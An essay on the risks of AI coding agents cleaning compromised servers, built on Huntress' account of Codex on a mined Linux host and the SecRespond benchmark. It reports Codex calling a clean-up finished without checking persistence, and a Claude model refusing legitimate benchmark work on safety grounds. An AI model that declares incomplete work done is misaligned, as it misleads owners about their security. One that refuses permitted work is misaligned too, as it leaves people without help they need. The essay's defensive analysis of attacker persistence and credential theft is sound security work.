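# Risks of letting AI coding agents run remediation commands on live, compromised systems

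## Incident response and what a coding agent brings to it

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run shell commands, see the output and choose the next step. Developers use these agents mainly to write and test software. But shell commands can inspect and change nearly everything on a computer, so people now also ask agents to diagnose and fix problems on their machines. Sometimes the problem is that an attacker has broken in. A compromised host is a computer on which an attacker can run code or has left a way to do so again. Remediation means the changes meant to end the compromise.

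An agent making those changes on a running machine may stop a symptom but leave the malware running, trust falsified output, break a service it does not understand, or delete traces that an investigator would need. Human responders made the same errors before agents existed, and much of the standard advice on incident response is meant to prevent them.

### What an intrusion leaves on a host

The most visible trace is usually a process, meaning a running program. Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions, found several malicious processes on one Linux machine. *Codex Red*, its account of the investigation, describes an attacker's program that mined cryptocurrency under the name systemd-logind, which is also the name of a standard Linux component that manages logins. The program's file was in a directory for temporary files, where the real component is never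 stored, but someone skimming a list of process names would probably miss it.

Killing such a process is rarely enough, because attackers install persistence mechanisms, which restart the malware or restore the attackers' access after a reboot or clean-up. On this machine, they included scheduled jobs (one named auto-upgrade to look like a system update), hidden background services, and device rules that reran the malware whenever a network interface changed.

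Accounts are easier to miss. In 2020 the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint advisory, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (full text in Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020; announced by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2020). It tells responders to look for accounts that appear to belong to the system but can open an interactive shell, and for extra entries in the file of keys that allow login without a password. An extra key is easy to overlook because it is one line of text that runs no process and doesn't slow the system down.

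The attackers also stole data from the machine that Huntress examined, including private login keys, cloud credentials, access tokens and the shell's command history. Deleting every malicious file doesn't remove the copies on the attackers' server, so the owner has to replace the stolen keys, credentials and tokens. The attackers had also deleted logs, so finding little on a host like this one is weak evidence that little happened there.

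### The usual order of response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current US guidance, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It replaced a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to the new edition, incidents were relatively rare then and usually over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. It organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, of which Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. It leaves out detailed technical procedures because these change too often for a static document, so it has no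 list of commands for an agent to run.

The substance of a response has changed less than the headings:

1. Responders investigate. They establish the sequence of events, which machines it touched, and the root cause, meaning the weakness through which the attacker got in. Nelson and colleagues want them to search other likely targets too, since a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.
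2. They preserve evidence and record their own actions. Most malware incidents never reach a court, but the authors still count the collected data as evidence.
3. They contain the intrusion, which means stopping it from spreading or doing more harm, for example by cutting the host off the network.
4. They eradicate it: they remove the attacker's programs, accounts and persistence mechanisms, and close the way in.
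5. They recover the service from a state known to be clean, by restoring backups or rebuilding the machine. Against a very capable attacker this can extend to replacing the hardware.

In practice the steps overlap, and recovery can start while the response is still under way. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough investigation competes with a quick return to normal. They also warn that leaving an attacker active in order to watch them is dangerous, because the attacker may reach more systems.

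The guidance suggests that organisations consider letting security tools carry out some containment and eradication automatically, such as quarantining malware or halting an infected container. It recommends more firmly that human handlers keep the ability to choose such actions manually. A coding agent fits awkwardly into this scheme because it can act without a person, as a quarantine tool does, but nobody configured the particular action in advance.

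### Mistakes that predate AI

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, date the language models capable of driving such agents to the end of 2022. Two years before that, the five agencies had listed seven common mistakes of system administrators who discover a compromise and want to act at once:

- Changing the affected systems before responders have saved their data. This can destroy the contents of memory, and the attacker may notice and switch methods.
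- Touching the attacker's infrastructure, for instance by pinging a server or looking up its domain name, which can reveal that the victim knows.
- Blocking that infrastructure too early. Attackers replace servers cheaply, and the defenders lose sight of what they are doing.
- Resetting passwords too early. The attacker probably holds several credentials and can use another, create new ones or forge login tickets.
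- Failing to collect and keep logs. The agencies ask for at least a year of them.
- Discussing the response over the same network that the attacker is in.
- Fixing only the symptoms. Their example is blocking one network address without finding out what the malicious program is or how it got there.

An agent can make most of these mistakes without doing anything that looks reckless. Looking up a strange domain name found in a configuration file is an obvious step, but it is the second mistake on the list. Coding agents also introduce a new form of the sixth. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent saves each message, command and result in a plain text file on the machine where it runs. If that machine is compromised, an attacker with access to the same account can presumably read the whole plan.

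The advice needs some adjusting for small cases, though. The agencies seem to have had a skilled intruder in a large organisation's network in mind, because they write about forged tickets and attackers who control the entire Active Directory, Microsoft's central store of accounts. On a single rented server with a cryptocurrency miner, the owner would probably learn little from watching the attacker for another week, and the keys on the disk are a good reason to cut the connection soon. The advice to collect evidence first suits small cases better, because saving a process list, the open connections and the logs takes minutes.

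### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic describes the agent as working in a loop, gathering context, taking action and verifying the result until the task is complete. The program surrounding the model, which Anthropic calls the harness, runs the commands and enforces the permissions, so the model never acts on the computer directly.

Suppose the owner of a healthy server types that the website is slow.

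1. The harness passes the sentence to the model, along with its standing instructions. The model replies with a request to run `ps aux --sort=-%cpu`, which lists the running processes with the busiest at the top.
2. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model works from.
3. The top line shows gzip, a compression program, at work on last night's backup and using nearly all of one processor core. The model proposes `renice -n 19 -p 4182`, which gives process number 4182 the lowest priority, and the harness asks the owner to confirm.
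4. The owner accepts. The model times a request to the website, gets a fast answer and reports success.

If process 4182 were a cryptocurrency miner that its author had named gzip, all four steps could run exactly as before. The final check would still pass, because it measures the website's speed, which is what the owner complained about. Something similar happened on the Linux machine in Huntress' *Codex Red*. Its owner already had OpenAI's agent Codex open for other work when the fans grew loud.

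Other properties of the loop matter more in an intrusion than in programming. The model receives information about the machine only through the text that commands return, and it receives nothing between commands. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the harness condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. An instruction such as "Delete nothing without a copy" could be lost this way. The company advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

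Permission settings determined what happened in steps 2 and 3. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for Codex. A sandbox limits what a command can technically do, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. An approval gate is a point where an action cannot run until an authorised person accepts it. On a user's own machine, Codex by default can write only to the current project's folder and temporary directories, and it cannot reach the network. These limits suit programming but block much remediation, since a malicious scheduled job, for example, may sit in a system directory. To let the agent clean the machine, the owner must grant exceptions one by one or widen the limits.

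Claude Code, by contrast, can run any command that its user could. A setting described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* determines how much it may do without asking. In manual mode, the user must approve most commands. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews commands and blocks those it rates as risky. In that mode, the owner in the example might never have seen the question in step 3. Nie and colleagues conclude from the research literature that security agents can now act, but that their builders have not yet set firm limits on their authority or made their behaviour open to audit.

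### Three kinds of command

It helps to sort remediation commands by what they do to the machine. Some only read information, such as those that list processes, print a file or show the scheduled jobs. Others make a reversible change, such as moving a suspicious file to another folder, disabling a scheduled job or adding a firewall rule. The rest make changes that cannot be undone, such as deleting a file without a copy or restarting a machine before anyone has saved its memory.

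Under OpenAI's "untrusted" approval policy, Codex runs known-safe read operations without asking but requests approval before any command that could change the machine's state. The policy does not distinguish reversible changes from irreversible ones, so Codex asks before either.

That second line is harder to draw because the same command can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. Killing a web server's process interrupts the service for a few seconds until it restarts. Killing a malicious process that has already deleted its own file from the disk may destroy the only copy of the program. Even a change that can be undone on the machine may alert the attacker. An administrator can remove a firewall rule in a moment, but an attacker who noticed it will still know that someone is looking. Commands that only read information, like the domain lookup on the agencies' list, can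 also alert the attacker.

Read-only commands also change the host. Each command starts a new process, which may overwrite remnants of an old one in memory. Under the usual Linux settings, the first read of a file after it has changed updates its last-access time, overwriting the record of when someone last opened it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security text gives only the general warning that hasty action modifies "volatile data", such as the contents of memory. A few careful reads do little damage, but an agent may well propose starting with a recursive search through every file on the disk, which can change a great many access times.

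All this applies to a live system, a running machine whose state changes during the response. Investigators can instead work on a frozen copy, a snapshot of the disk at one moment. They can examine the copy with tools from a clean computer, and repeating a search gives the same result. But a disk copy doesn't capture the machine's memory, running processes or open network connections, and some malware exists only in memory.

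On a live system, investigators get every answer through software that the attacker may have altered. Wake, writing for the training organisation SANS, describes an attack of June 2026 that poisoned more than 1,500 packages in a software collection for Arch Linux. Where the malware gained administrator rights, it installed a rootkit that hid its tracks from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Wake writes that such a machine would look clean in many incident-response workflows. An agent with a shell on the compromised host faces the same problem, often while the attacker is still active.

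### Why people turn to an agent

The five agencies suggest bringing in an outside specialist firm. Nelson and colleagues describe incident handlers who are on staff, on contract or on call from a partner. A developer with one rented server has none of these but already has a coding agent open.

Attackers also move fast. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, let strangers run code on a server. Attacks began less than 24 hours after researchers disclosed it, and Huntress reports mass exploitation within the next 24. These figures don't directly measure how quickly an owner must react once attackers are inside, but a script can copy a folder of keys in seconds, so a consultant who can't start for several days is little help against it.

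A coding agent is probably most useful in the investigation. The joint advisory lists sixteen kinds of evidence to collect from a host, from parent-child process relationships to DNS settings, plus further checks for Linux. Most of this work is reading. It is tedious and well documented, and an agent can do much of it in minutes. Because its model was trained on Linux documentation, an agent might also check for things a developer wouldn't know to look for, such as udev rules that launch programs.

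## A Linux compromise in which the owner relied on Codex

Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a Linux machine at a technology organisation, on which a developer was building two web applications with Codex. At least two groups of attackers were active on the machine between 19 March and 16 April 2026. The developer asked Codex to audit and clean the machine while Huntress was investigating the same intrusion. For the period before Huntress' software was running, the analysts relied heavily on Codex's chat and session logs, which recorded what the developer had asked and when.

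### The loud fans

On 19 March at 15:07, the developer wrote to Codex, "My fans are running very loud." The miner disguised as systemd-logind had been producing the cryptocurrency Monero for an attacker since the machine started. Codex suggested limiting the processor's speed (CPU throttling). The developer entered a command in the terminal and the noise stopped. "That worked… Silent. Perfect. Resolved," the developer replied, and went back to the web applications.

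The silence was not evidence of the cause, because a miner also gives off less heat on a slower processor, though it earns less. A list of processes sorted by processor use might well have exposed the miner, because the real systemd-logind does very little work and would rarely appear near the top. Huntress doesn't report whether Codex checked such a list before giving its advice.

Soon afterwards, the developer installed Huntress' endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on a machine, reports it to a separate server and raises alerts. The first alerts came quickly, and some were about attackers other than the one who had caused the fan noise.

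### Three miners and a theft

Huntress sorts the malicious activity into three clusters. Actor A installed the miner that the developer had heard, and a single scheduled job restarted it at every boot. Huntress thinks this compromise dates from 2024 because the miner was compiled in August of that year, but the attacker could have installed it much later.

Actor B ran a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that earned money in several ways. Its first script set up a job that ran twice a day and two hidden background services. It also started a second miner, along with programs that sell the victim's bandwidth and let strangers route traffic through the victim's connection. Another script looked for rival miners roughly every 45 seconds and killed them, so on a machine like this, the disappearance of a miner from the process list is weak evidence that anyone has cleaned up.

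Codex killed one miner, apparently Actor A's, and removed some scheduled jobs. About an hour after it removed the miner, an encoded command downloaded the programs of Actor C, who mainly stole credentials. Actors B and C shared a network address, so Huntress suspects that they are connected. Huntress doesn't claim that Codex's clean-up provoked the new attack, though the timing might suggest it. Actor B already had a job downloading malware on a timer.

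Actor C's script tried five download methods until one worked. It then installed the false auto-upgrade job and the device rules, and marked files as immutable. An ordinary delete command fails on such a file, even for an administrator, until someone removes the mark. Actor C also installed a third miner.

The attackers next tried to shut down the EDR software, then collected and uploaded files. They took the login keys, cloud credentials, shell history, credentials for Git code repositories, the .env files where web applications keep passwords, and the environment variables of running processes. Their script also queried the internal address from which a cloud server can obtain temporary credentials.

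Huntress counts 15 categories of stolen data and eight persistence mechanisms. Its published list of the data has only 12 entries, two of which are files the theft script created for its own use, and its summary of the persistence mechanisms lists seven. The totals may come from a finer count, but readers can't reproduce them.

Another security company, Wiz, provides independent evidence that attacks of this kind were common. Its *React2Shell* (2025) describes campaigns that exploited the flaw from December onwards. Attackers installed Monero miners under names resembling system processes, killed competing miners, and searched for .env files, login keys and cloud credentials. Wiz calls much of this activity opportunistic. The developer's attackers were probably scanning the internet for any vulnerable server, which affects how soon they would return.

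### The return and the reinfection

On 6 April, Huntress recorded at least 28 downloads of a miner's installer and 16 of a second program, all from Actor B's server. The attackers again tried to stop the EDR software. Five minutes later they cleared the shell history and ran an encoded command that deleted more than 40 log files, including records of logins, the kernel, the firewall and installed packages. Huntress detected each deletion, but after that its analysts had to rely on their own alerts and process history.

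By 16 April someone had rebuilt the machine, and Huntress was finishing its account of the case. Attackers then infected it again. A process downloaded a script from the server that Actor B had used before, and the same kind of credential-stealing program followed.

This time Huntress identified a likely way in. One of the developer's applications used Next.js 15.4.6, a framework for building websites, and React 19.1.0, the software Next.js depends on. Both versions contain the React2Shell vulnerability (CVE-2025-55182). According to React (2025), the flaw is in how the server turns browser requests into function calls. An attacker can exploit it with a crafted request, without logging in. Huntress says only that the activity is consistent with exploitation of this flaw, so the link is an inference, though a strong one given the versions.

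A fix had been available since 3 December 2025, fifteen weeks before the developer complained about the fans. According to Next.js' *Security Advisory* (2025), upgrading from 15.4.6 to 15.4.8 fixed the flaw, and there was no workaround. CISA added the flaw to its public list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 December, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *React security advisory (AV25-804)* (2025).

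Huntress concludes that incomplete remediation advice, "whether AI-driven or otherwise", leaves footholds behind. Even without a leftover foothold, a rebuilt machine can be reinfected if the owner reinstalls the same vulnerable application, because the attacker can repeat the original request. It would not have helped much if Actor B had lost interest, because others were also exploiting React2Shell. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) describes a separate operation that had exploited it successfully more than 900 times. That operation's storage held over 30,000 unique .env filenames from 10 to 21 April, the period when the reinfection took place.

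Huntress says that monitoring, expert analysis, removal of every persistence mechanism and hardening advice finally secured the machine. The advice included updating React and Next.js. Huntress doesn't mention replacing the stolen keys and passwords, though its advice may have included this. Next.js recommended that its users do so after patching.

### Why Codex missed so much

Huntress gave Codex an informal grade of C+. It credited Codex with identifying some of the threats, shutting down malicious processes and making useful changes to the machine's security settings. It offered three explanations for Codex's shortcomings.

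One explanation is that Codex could respond only to what it observed when it ran a command, and the attackers stole the credentials while it wasn't monitoring. This is convincing but incomplete, because Huntress' software was already installed before the theft, and the attackers had just tried to switch it off. Continuous monitoring gave the analysts a record of the theft but didn't prevent it.

Huntress also says that Codex ran without root access (administrator rights) and so "likely couldn't inspect" system-wide scheduled jobs, device rules and system services. That seems doubtful, because on most Linux systems an ordinary user can read these settings, although only an administrator can change them. OpenAI allows Codex to inspect files even in its most restrictive sandbox mode. The lack of root access would therefore better explain why Codex couldn't delete the false auto-upgrade job than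 why it failed to find it. Actor B had also placed two hidden services in the user's own configuration folder, where Codex wouldn't have needed root access.

Codex may also have been able to get root access more easily than Huntress implies. Actor C's script tried to get it through sudo, the command for running something as administrator, in case the account required no password. The script left a job in a system directory, which suggests that this worked. If Codex was running under the same account, it could have asked the developer for permission to use sudo in the same way.

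The last explanation is that Codex was racing Actor B's script. While Codex killed miners and removed scheduled jobs, the script installed new ways back in, and Codex declared the work finished without checking them. This is probably the best of the three explanations, because it would apply to any responder who cleans a machine item by item while the attacker can still reach it. Disconnecting the machine from the network first would have stopped new downloads, but programs already on the disk could have kept reinstalling themselves.

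None of this accounts for the vulnerable application. Its version numbers would normally be in a package file in the project folder, where Codex was probably already working, since it was helping to build the applications. Reading the file takes one command and no special rights. The training data of a model trained before December 2025 wouldn't have covered React2Shell, but the usual package manager can compare installed versions with a public list of flaws. Next.js had also published a small tool that checks the version and updates it. Both need network access, which Codex would normally have had to ask for.

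Huntress' analysts also didn't identify the flaw until the reinfection, almost four weeks after their first alerts. They understandably didn't know how the attackers first got in, because their software was installed partway through the compromise. A monitoring service also watches what programs do, and may have no mandate to review a customer's application code. Still, the application remained open to the same attack even though the developer was using both an agent and a professional service.

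### Codex's commands among the alerts

The EDR software raised alerts about Codex as well as the attackers. In one example, Codex loaded a saved copy of the user's shell settings, discarded error messages, and used curl to check whether a web server on the same machine had a file available. This was part of an ordinary health check on one of the developer's applications, but an attacker looking for local services might run something very similar. Attackers also tend to chain several operations into one line and hide the output.

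Codex's attempts at remediation added to the confusion because the developer had asked it to act as an incident responder. The analysts had to match the timestamps of alerts with the prompts in Codex's logs to work out who had run what. Huntress calls this time-consuming but doesn't say how many hours it took, and it doesn't report anyone dismissing a real attack as Codex's work.

The same logs also helped the investigation by recording the complaint about the fans and the developer's belief that throttling had solved the problem. If the developer had typed the commands without an agent, the analysts would have had to infer each one's purpose from the shell history, which the attackers repeatedly cleared.

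### What Codex caused and what it failed to prevent

Codex apparently didn't let the attackers in. Actor A's miner was running before the developer mentioned the fans. Huntress describes the vulnerable application as "vibecoded", meaning an AI wrote it from plain-language requests, but doesn't say which tool chose the outdated versions. It also doesn't report that Codex broke a service or deleted anything the developer needed.

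Codex did directly cause two harms. Its advice removed the only symptom the developer had noticed, and its commands slowed the analysts' work. Losing the symptom probably did limited damage here, because the developer installed monitoring soon afterwards anyway. It could have been much worse for someone who took the symptom's disappearance as proof that the system was fixed and stopped looking.

Codex failed to prevent the theft, the deleted logs and the reinfection, but so did everyone else involved. It's hard to say how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Finding the miner on 19 March might have led the developer to disconnect the machine before Actor C arrived. But if the developer had only killed the miner and left the application online, Actor B could still have got in.

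The case provides little evidence about agents acting unsupervised, because the developer read the suggestion about throttling, applied it and judged the result. Huntress doesn't state which permissions Codex had during the later clean-up. Under OpenAI's default settings, Codex would have needed the developer's approval to remove a scheduled job. Someone who doesn't suspect malware, or doesn't know where it hides, can approve every step of an incomplete repair.

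Huntress also has a commercial interest in how readers see the case because it sells the monitoring and human analysis that it recommends in place of an agent. It is fairly candid in its full account, which includes the attackers' return and the reinfection. Both are missing from the version in its April threat round-up (Huntress, 2026), which also carried news about its EDR product. That version presents exploitation of React2Shell as the analysts' finding, without the caution of the full account, and ends with "The SOC cleaned up the mess", referring to Huntress' team of analysts.

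One incident can't show how often agents make such mistakes, and Huntress is unlikely to see a representative sample. A developer whose agent found the miner and updated the application after the first complaint might never have installed Huntress's software.

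## When a compromised system counts as repaired

The developer in the case that Huntress described called the problem resolved once the fans went quiet, though the miner was still running. A mining infection gives an agent at least four different things to fix:

- the symptom, which is what the owner notices, such as noise, heat or a slow website
- the running malware, meaning the attacker's program as it executes now
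- the persistence mechanisms
- the root cause, such as a weak password or an unpatched application.

Stolen secrets are a fifth problem, which no command on the host can solve. The owner has to revoke each stolen key or password at every service that accepts it.

### What each fix leaves behind

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately compromised ten cloud servers to test how AI agents respond to intrusions. One server ran CentOS, a version of Linux, and had a weak password for root, the administrator's account. The simulated attacker guessed the password over SSH, the usual tool for remote login, and installed a miner with three persistence mechanisms: a scheduled job, a line in the file of commands that root's shell runs when it starts, and a background service called system-update-helper. Another user's shell history also contained a database password, which anyone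 with root access could read.

| What the owner does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the processor down | The fans go quiet and the miner earns less | The miner, everything that restarts it, and the weak password |
| Kills the miner's process | The processor is free until the miner restarts | The program file, the three persistence mechanisms and the weak password |
| Removes the job, the start-up line and the service, then kills the process and deletes its file | Nothing that the owner knows of restarts the miner | The weak password, and anything the search missed |
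| Sets a strong root password | The attacker can't guess the way in again | Any key or account that the attacker added, and whatever the attacker copied |
| Changes the database password | The copied password stops working | Whatever the attacker did with it in the meantime |

The order of these fixes matters. The start-up line runs when root opens a shell, so an owner who kills the process and then logs in to check the clean-up may restart the miner. Fixing the root password first doesn't help much, since code already running as root can create another account. It's usually better to disconnect the server from the network, remove the persistence mechanisms before or together with the process, and fix the password before reconnecting.

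Some changes fall into two of the categories. On another of the ten servers, a Redis database accepted commands from anyone on the internet, and the attacker used it to add a login key to root's list of accepted keys. The key is a persistence mechanism, but it is also a new entry point that doesn't depend on Redis. An agent has to remove the key and close the database to public access, but after doing only one it could honestly report that it had fixed the entry point.

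### Why a quiet machine proves little

A useful test of a repair is one that a bad repair would probably fail. Checking whether the symptoms have stopped doesn't meet that standard, because they also stop after many bad repairs. The symptoms of a cryptominer, for example, may stop because the attacker paused it, a rival's malware killed it, or the owner slowed the processor.

Some intrusions never produce a symptom at all, because copying a folder of keys doesn't make the fans spin.

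### Better tests

Monitoring from outside the host is probably the most valuable test, because it doesn't rely on output from the host. For example, a hosting provider's traffic records can show that a server is still contacting a mining pool even when its process list looks normal. The kernel rootkit that Wake described is a good reason to want such records.

Monitoring also has to continue after the attackers are evicted. Sophos' *Tales from the trenches remote access tools* describes an older case in which an organisation had closed the attackers' ways in, changed its credentials and set up two-factor authentication for all remote access. Two months later, its EDR software caught a backdoor called PlugX running inside a legitimate Windows process. The investigators suspected that the attackers were trying to get back in. The eviction seems to have been done well, and the organisation's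 systems would presumably have passed a check on the day it finished.

Rebooting a system is a reasonable way to test whether malware is gone, though a poor way to remove it. Infosec Institute's *Threat Hunting* warns that a reboot may trigger the next stage of the attack if the persistence mechanisms still work. The owner should therefore save any evidence in memory and remove the known persistence mechanisms before rebooting. If the malware then comes back, the search for those mechanisms was incomplete.

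If the malware doesn't come back after a reboot, the owner has learned less, because many persistence mechanisms have other triggers. On the machine Huntress examined, one malicious job ran at 3:30 and 15:30 each day and another ran at midnight. Someone who rebooted at 16:00 and checked the process list at 16:10 would have seen neither. A change in a network interface triggered the device rules on that machine, and a login triggers the start-up line on the CentOS server. A more demanding test would be to reboot, log in, restart the network and leave the machine running under outside monitoring for at least a full day.

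The search for persistence mechanisms should cover every type, even those for which there is no particular evidence. Wang and colleagues list 21 across Linux and Windows. Besides the obvious scheduled jobs and services, the list includes extra login keys, rules that grant administrator rights without a password, a library that the system loads into every program, and altered web-server settings. Some mechanisms aren't ordinary files. On one of the Windows servers, the attacker planted a trigger inside the database that ran whenever someone logged in to it. An agent's report should list the types it checked, because "no persistence found" doesn't show how thorough the search was.

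Someone has to try the entry point to test whether it is closed. After fixing the CentOS server, the owner could try to log in with the old password. After upgrading a vulnerable web application, the owner could repeat the attacker's request in a harmless form and confirm that the server rejects it. The new version number in a package file is weaker evidence, because a web server may keep running the old code until it restarts. Stolen keys need a similar check with the services that accept them. The old key should fail, and the access records should show whether anyone used it after the theft.

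The owner also has to check that the machine still does its job. A server with no malware and no working website isn't repaired.

None of these tests can prove that a host is clean. Rebuilding the machine from a clean source greatly reduces the need to search the old disk for persistence mechanisms, so it's often the safer choice for a single server. But rebuilding doesn't close the entry point or revoke stolen keys, and attackers reinfected the rebuilt machine in the Codex case.

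### The odds of finding everything

Suppose a host has eight persistence mechanisms, the number Huntress counted, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so at least one is more likely than not to survive. One may be enough for the attacker, because a single scheduled job can download everything again. To have a 90% chance of finding all eight, the search would need about a 98.7% chance of finding each one.

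A real search probably doesn't miss each mechanism independently. If it either finds all eight mechanisms or misses all eight, the chance of finding everything is 90%. If it never misses more than one, the chance falls to 20%, because the eight one-in-ten chances of a miss add up to 80%.

A second search helps if it misses different things from the first. Two independent searches would together have a 99% chance of finding each mechanism and a 92% chance of finding all eight. But an agent that repeats its own commands will probably miss the same things twice. A different tool, or a search of the disk from a clean computer, is a better second check.

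The average score for detecting persistence in SecRespond is not a valid probability for this calculation, because it includes partial credit and averages over very different mechanisms. The score was 58.8%, which would give a meaningless 1.4% chance of finding all eight. On the CentOS server, all 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested got full marks for finding the scheduled job and the service, but only eight models found the start-up line.

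### How agents did on ten compromised servers

SecRespond (July 2026), by researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is the most detailed measurement of this kind of work. The researchers chose their scenarios after studying 372 real compromised cloud hosts. They attacked ten servers over a network, using real vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, and then took a snapshot of each disk. Eight of the servers ran Linux, and all eight had a miner. The other two ran Windows.

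Each agent received read-only access to the disk copy, along with the alerts and scan results from a commercial security product. The researchers designed the attacks so that 30–40% of the attacker's actions raised an alert and the rest left only traces on the disk. The agent had to report on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the server's configuration, and write a remediation plan. All 23 models ran in the same harness, the open-source coding agent OpenCode.

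Security experts divided the ten servers into 280 checkpoints, with separate scores for detection and planning. For detection, an agent could earn one point each for finding a problem, citing specific evidence and attributing it correctly. For planning, it could earn one point for a correct fix and another for completeness, which included verification steps, side effects and unusual cases. A correct fix with no check afterwards therefore earned one of the two planning points.

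The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Model | Detection | Planning | Detecting persistence | Planning its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 | 79.0 | 46.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 68.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 71.3 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 56.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 | 48.7 | 24.1 |

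No model completely solved any of the servers, and every model did better at detection than at planning. In one extreme case, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection and 33.3% for planning on a server that the attacker had entered through Log4j, a software component with a famous flaw.

The models' average detection score was 75.4% for the attacker's programs, files and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models following the alerts and rarely searching the rest of the host. The results on the CentOS server fit that explanation, since no model averaged more than 0.67 points out of 3 on a checkpoint that required a comprehensive search for persistence. The Redis results fit less well, because most models found the extra login key and a malicious start-up service even though the two alerts covered only a remote shell and its connection.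 A model's familiarity with a type of attack may matter as much as the alerts do.

According to Wang and colleagues, the plans scored low largely because they were incomplete, so this doesn't mean that the models mostly proposed harmful commands. A typical plan correctly killed a malicious process or deleted a file, but didn't replace the leaked credentials, block the attacker's outgoing connections or check that the legitimate service still worked. On the CentOS server, 16 of the 23 plans scored zero for restarting the services and confirming the result.

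Some of these omissions would have mattered a great deal. On one Windows server, the attacker had got in by guessing a helpdesk account's password and had then taken over a service with weak permissions. Most agents' plans removed the persistence mechanisms but left the password and the service unchanged. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing them. On the other Windows server, models detected the database trigger, but almost none planned to remove it. On a server infected by a malicious package, most models advised replacing the leaked credentials but didn't say what to do about each kind.

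One of the servers closely resembles the machine in the Codex case. It ran a Next.js application with a flaw that let an attacker execute code, and it had a disguised miner. The vulnerability scan reported nothing, but most models still traced the intrusion to the flaw in Next.js, which Codex apparently never did for its user. They did worse outside the application's folder, where many missed a malicious shared library and an extra login key. Few recommended repeating the attack after the upgrade to confirm it no longer worked.

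The instructions probably explain much of the difference from Codex. Every agent in the benchmark was told that the server was compromised and that it had to write a vulnerability report, whereas Codex's user first asked about loud fans.

Claude Opus 4.7's lead also depends on leaving out one server. It refused every attempt at the server with the malicious package, citing safety, and produced no report. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine servers. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its scores to about 71% for detection and 59% for planning. Claude Opus 4.6 would then lead on detection, with 78.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on planning, with 61.2%. Zero seems the fairer score for choosing an agent to use in an emergency, because a refusal leaves the owner without a plan.

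### How far to trust the scores

Three models graded the reports: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. All three were also among the models being tested, but none gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own developer. A security expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores, and the expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs. The models were slightly stricter than the expert. The grading therefore seems sound, at least as a measure of how well the reports matched the checklist.

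It's less clear how well the scores predict a live repair. Nobody ran the plans, so a command could earn full marks and still fail on the real machine. A disk copy also has no running processes and no attacker reinstalling malware while the agent works. But in some ways the test was harder than a live response, because an agent on a live machine can see that a fix failed and try another. Some agents that wrote incomplete plans might have noticed the missing steps as they worked.

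The models are also no longer the newest, and later ones may well do better. Successive versions of Claude Opus improved from 69.5% to 79.0% for detection and from 56.4% to 65.7% for planning, but Kimi K2.6 planned worse than K2.5.

Wang and colleagues compare the agents with a conventional scanner but not with human responders, and the expert who checked the grading didn't investigate the servers. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a planning score of 66% is better or worse than a consultant would achieve, or how it compares with a developer working alone without security training, which is the comparison that matters to many owners.

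### Scanners and written procedures

The scanner did much worse than the agents on average. It examined the same disks by matching files against known malware, installed packages against a list of vulnerabilities, and settings against fixed rules. It scored 43.6% for detecting the attacker's programs, files and addresses, and 2.1% for persistence, where the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, scored 38.4%. A malicious scheduled job may contain no known malware and break no rule, but an agent can read its command and assess whether a server would need to run it.

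This is good evidence that an agent adds something to a scanner of this type. It's weaker evidence about older tools in general, since the scanner wasn't designed to analyse persistence. A simple script that lists every scheduled job, service and login key would have been a more demanding comparison, though somebody would still have had to judge the results. The scanner scored 50.0% on known vulnerabilities, higher than four of the models. A sensible owner would run a scanner as well and give the agent its output, much as the researchers did.

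The agents performed considerably better with written instructions. The researchers gave several models an incident-response team's general routines, along with templates for the reports and plans. The instructions contained no answers for the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 68% to 88% in detecting persistence and from 49% to 75% in planning its removal. GPT-5.4's planning score on the CentOS server rose from 26% to 83%.

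Such a large jump suggests that GPT-5.4 could already produce most of the necessary steps but had left them out. But some of the gain may be less useful than it looks, because the scoring rewarded plans that included verification, and a template can prompt a model to add a verification step even if it hasn't identified what to verify. Running the plans would have helped show how much of the gain was useful.

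The instructions also lowered GLM-5.1's detection score, by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues think the model worked through the listed categories and then stopped, so it missed traces it would otherwise have found. An owner who gives an agent a checklist should probably tell it to keep looking after the last item.

### A developer, Claude Code and the LiteLLM malware

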